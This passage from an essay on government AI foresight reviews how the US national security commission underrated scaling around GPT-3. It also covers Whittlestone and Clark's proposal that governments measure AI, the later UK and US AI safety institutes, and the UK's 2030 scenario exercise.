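At least one agency could test AI in depth. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) describes how NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated more than a hundred face recognition systems in 2019. NIST found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups, and supported this with about 1,200 extra pages of technical analysis. It had a reason to test face recognition because police forces and border agencies were buying it. Language models had few government customers in 2019, so the shortage of staff was partly a result of officials' choices about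 which areas to staff.

Official bodies knew about the general problem. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) repeated a 2019 finding that the federal workforce had "a major deficit in AI knowledge and technical expertise". Five months later, the commission's *Final Report* (2021) called the talent deficit in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the greatest impediment to being ready for AI by 2025. The report proposed a digital service academy to train new officials, a civilian reserve of part-time experts, and a corps for technologists already in government.

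The commissioners mostly wanted these people to buy, build and use AI. In October 2020 they asked Congress for $5 million for an army programme to train staff in AI and data science, about as much as Branwen thought a single training run of GPT-3 had cost. They also backed a navy college that would teach 40,000 people online. Graduates of either might get better at procurement without ever reading a paper on scaling. The commissioners came closer to foresight when they proposed that the Pentagon's research office bring its scattered technology scouts together and give them more money for commercial data and a fellowship programme for technologists.

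### A commission of insiders

This explanation fits the commission least well, because the commission had the expertise it found missing elsewhere. Congress created it in 2018, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it as "stacked with industry insiders". Eric Schmidt, the chairman, had run Google. Andrew Moore led AI for Google's cloud business and had been dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business. Jason Matheny had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm before founding CSET.

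Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was closer still to GPT-3. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, supplied the computers that trained GPT-3, and licensed the model in September 2020. Horvitz had also founded the Stanford study whose 2016 panel described AI as a collection of specialized systems.

The commissioners noticed GPT-3 early. In the letter that opened their October 2020 report, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, mentioned a text generator whose output read "as if written by a human". They took it as a sign that steady research had become a "step function in AI capabilities". The scaling papers showed almost the opposite. Kaplan and colleagues had found a smooth curve, and GPT-3 was a large move along it. The phrase had some basis, because individual abilities did jump. But a step function is flat between jumps, and one jump can't be used to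 predict the size or date of the next, so a reader who took away only the jump had no trend to extrapolate.

In its January draft final report, NSCAI wrote that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise", because people could anticipate how research would turn into applications. A few pages later it called forecasting AI difficult and gave the recent breakthroughs in language as an example of a surprise. These statements can both be true, since applications usually follow research by some years. But the commission was confident only about applications of existing research, and it expected many of the most important effects to come from algorithms that were in some cases more than a decade old.

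Its account of the research to come had five headings:

| Frontier | What the commission expected to help | What GPT-3 suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of people and machines | Research on trust and delegated authority, and systems that summarize and converse | A general text predictor could already summarize and converse, with errors |
| New ways of learning | Smaller datasets, simulated data, and neural networks combined with symbolic rules | More unlabelled text and a larger network also worked |
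| Computing on small devices | Specialized chips that use less energy | The strongest model needed about 350 gigabytes just to store its parameters |
| Reasoning | Structured stores of common-sense knowledge | The model picked up some common sense from text |
| More general AI | Progress on all of the above | One model could attempt many tasks from a few examples |

Several of these expectations proved accurate. Developers now use simulated data heavily, and many people work alongside AI systems every day. But the list omitted scaling, the method behind the text generator that had so impressed the co-chairs. NSCAI drew on legitimate sources for other methods. For the frontier of reasoning, it cited Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people had been writing by hand since the 1980s. For hybrid methods, it cited Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of relying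 on deep learning alone.

Elsewhere in the draft, the commission did discuss computing power, but as a problem of access. It worried that the cost was shutting universities and small companies out of the most advanced research, and it wanted a national research infrastructure to share computing resources more widely. It missed a related point. If results depend so heavily on computing power that universities cannot compete, then the amount of computing power that companies plan to buy can help predict those results.

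The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its *Final Report* in March. The passage on more general AI, which the draft had called "decades away", still opened by saying that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies". The report also repeated the draft's note about narrow tasks and labelled data word for word, after two months of revision by a body with this membership.

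One possible reason is that nobody with influence read the notes. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records that the commissioners approved the final report unanimously, but they could approve hundreds of pages of recommendations without checking the footnotes. Forecasting was also not their main job. The preface to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* gives their task as making recommendations to the President and Congress to advance the development of AI for national security, so they could have treated a chapter on how AI works as background.

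"Decades away" looks like a sincere belief, though carelessness might explain the note. The members had reasons to exaggerate how soon powerful AI would arrive. Some led companies that sold computing to the government, and the commission asked for a $40 billion investment that it called a "modest down payment for future breakthroughs", according to VentureBeat. A distant date for general AI did not help that request, but it did suit companies that preferred not to be regulated, so this evidence of sincerity is not conclusive. The date was also close to the answers machine learning researchers gave in every survey of the period.

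The commission had plenty of machine learning expertise, and its experts shared the outlook of their field, but it had less hands-on experience with models. None of its fifteen members worked for OpenAI or DeepMind, and most were executives, investors or senior administrators, who rarely have time to test models themselves.

Almost any specialist hired in 2020 could have corrected the note on labelled data, because that was a question of fact. But only a minority of specialists expected scaling to go much further, so a foresight office that hired one at random would probably have got somebody who did not. The shortage of specialists is therefore a better explanation for factual errors and for omissions, as in *Global Trends 2040*, than for forecast dates that were too late. Even for that report, the explanation is only plausible, because the National Intelligence Council has not published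 who worked on its pages about AI.

### A proposal to measure AI

In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments measure AI themselves, which would make officials less dependent on whose opinion they happened to hear. Whittlestone worked at a research centre in Cambridge, and Clark was at Anthropic after several years at OpenAI. They argued that governments learned about AI by convening experts, which was too slow and too improvised. They compared measuring AI to measuring inflation, which finance ministries track through figures rather than by consulting a panel of experts each time.

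Measuring an AI system means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about it, such as how well it does a task. Monitoring means repeating the measurement so that changes show up. Monitoring was essential for seeing the trend in language models, because a single score for GPT-3 could not show how performance improved as models grew larger.

Whittlestone and Clark cited the Baidu study and the January 2020 scaling law as promising signs that some future progress was predictable. They compared both findings with Moore's law, the trend in chip density that had helped governments plan for cheaper computing. They also wanted officials to track AI's inputs as well as its outputs. Analysts could estimate the computing power and money behind each result from published papers, and rising inputs might give an earlier warning than test scores or products on sale.

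They thought governments should do the core of this work in-house, even when paying universities or companies for some of it. Staff who set the questions would be more likely to get answers useful to policymakers, and would build skills that other departments could use. An outside supplier might also lose interest or go out of business.

The proposal was good but had some weak points. The paper described scaling laws as giving "a high-level indication" of what future systems can do, but they predict a model's loss much better than its abilities. Clark made this point himself six months later in a paper with Ganguli and colleagues. Most of the worked examples concerned images, faces and robots. Under the proposal, governments would test systems already on the market, with no special access to companies' secrets, so officials would have seen each new model at about the same time as everyone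 else. Clark's employer also stood to gain if governments took large models seriously, and a wary official would almost certainly have noticed this.

The paper came out too late to influence the reports of March 2021, but governments could have run a small version of the scheme in 2020. One analyst could have kept a table of every large language model, with its size, training compute and scores, and updated it every quarter. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such monitoring, new AI products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried lawmaking. Less than two years later, the European Parliament was adding rules for generative models to a bill that the Commission had drafted without them.

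### What governments built after ChatGPT

Britain went furthest in building this expertise. The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, and the investor Ian Hogarth took it over in June. He reported that his department then employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The taskforce hired quickly from universities and companies. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then it was advertising research posts at up to £145,000 a year, and it has since built a technical staff of more than a hundred. The pay was still well below what frontier labs offered, so the pay gap had been less of a barrier to hiring than it seemed.

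The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST, the agency that had tested face recognition. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British institute now produces numerical estimates of the kind that the older outlooks lacked. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. If that continues, the length would grow eightfold in two years. A foresight team can use such a figure in a scenario and check later whether the trend held.

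It is hard to say whether these institutes predict better than officials did in 2021, because they mostly test existing models, and measuring a trend is different from forecasting it. Scoring their foresight would require dated predictions with probabilities, preferably made before companies announced the next model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still lists tracking capabilities as something governments need to do. It asks for compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers, and warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. These measures go well beyond the tests of commercial products that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

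### Five futures for 2030

*Global Trends 2040* is better compared with *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science). GO-Science drew on more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, and wrote much of the material quickly for the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. It then imagined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2^5 = 32 possible combinations. After the team had thrown out the incoherent ones, 13 remained, and the experts voted to choose five. GO-Science scored each on a scale from 1 to 5:

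| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

GO-Science assumed in all five scenarios that scaling would continue. It listed scaling among the "more certain" drivers of change because more computing power and data had generally made models more capable, and companies planned to use about ten times as much computing power for the next generation. It also reported the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly in larger models, and noted that good training text might run out as early as 2026.

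The team listed the most extreme outcome, an AI system that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every mental task, among its wildcards, which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. It gave general AI a more prominent place. The high end of its capability scale begins with "Initial AGI", and two of its five scenarios sit at that end. The American outlook of 2021 had mentioned AGI only in a note on a chart.

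Nearly three years on, the range of scenarios has held up well, although AI Disappoints, in which models improve more slowly than many people expected, already looks wrong on capability. The passages on what AI could do in 2023 became outdated sooner. GO-Science said software agents could manage only fairly basic tasks alone, and asked whether truly autonomous ones would exist by 2030. Coding agents became reliable enough for everyday use in late 2025. This is no great failure, because a scenario exercise is supposed to leave the question open, but it suggests that the team still somewhat underestimated the pace of progress.

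New expertise inside government may not explain the difference. By late 2023 anybody could use ChatGPT, and opinion among machine learning researchers had already shifted. GO-Science consulted experts much as earlier teams had, but its experts had changed their minds. It also gave no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the team thought "AI Disappoints" had a one-in-three chance or a one-in-twenty chance.

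Expert opinion has not settled since then. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science and AI laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2025) advised the US government that language models "remain fundamentally limited" by their lack of common sense and of any formal representation of knowledge. The commission had said much the same in 2021. An official who received advice like this in 2020 could have done little except accept or ignore it. An official with an in-house testing team can ask the laboratory to name a task that language models will still fail in two years, and have the team test the models then.
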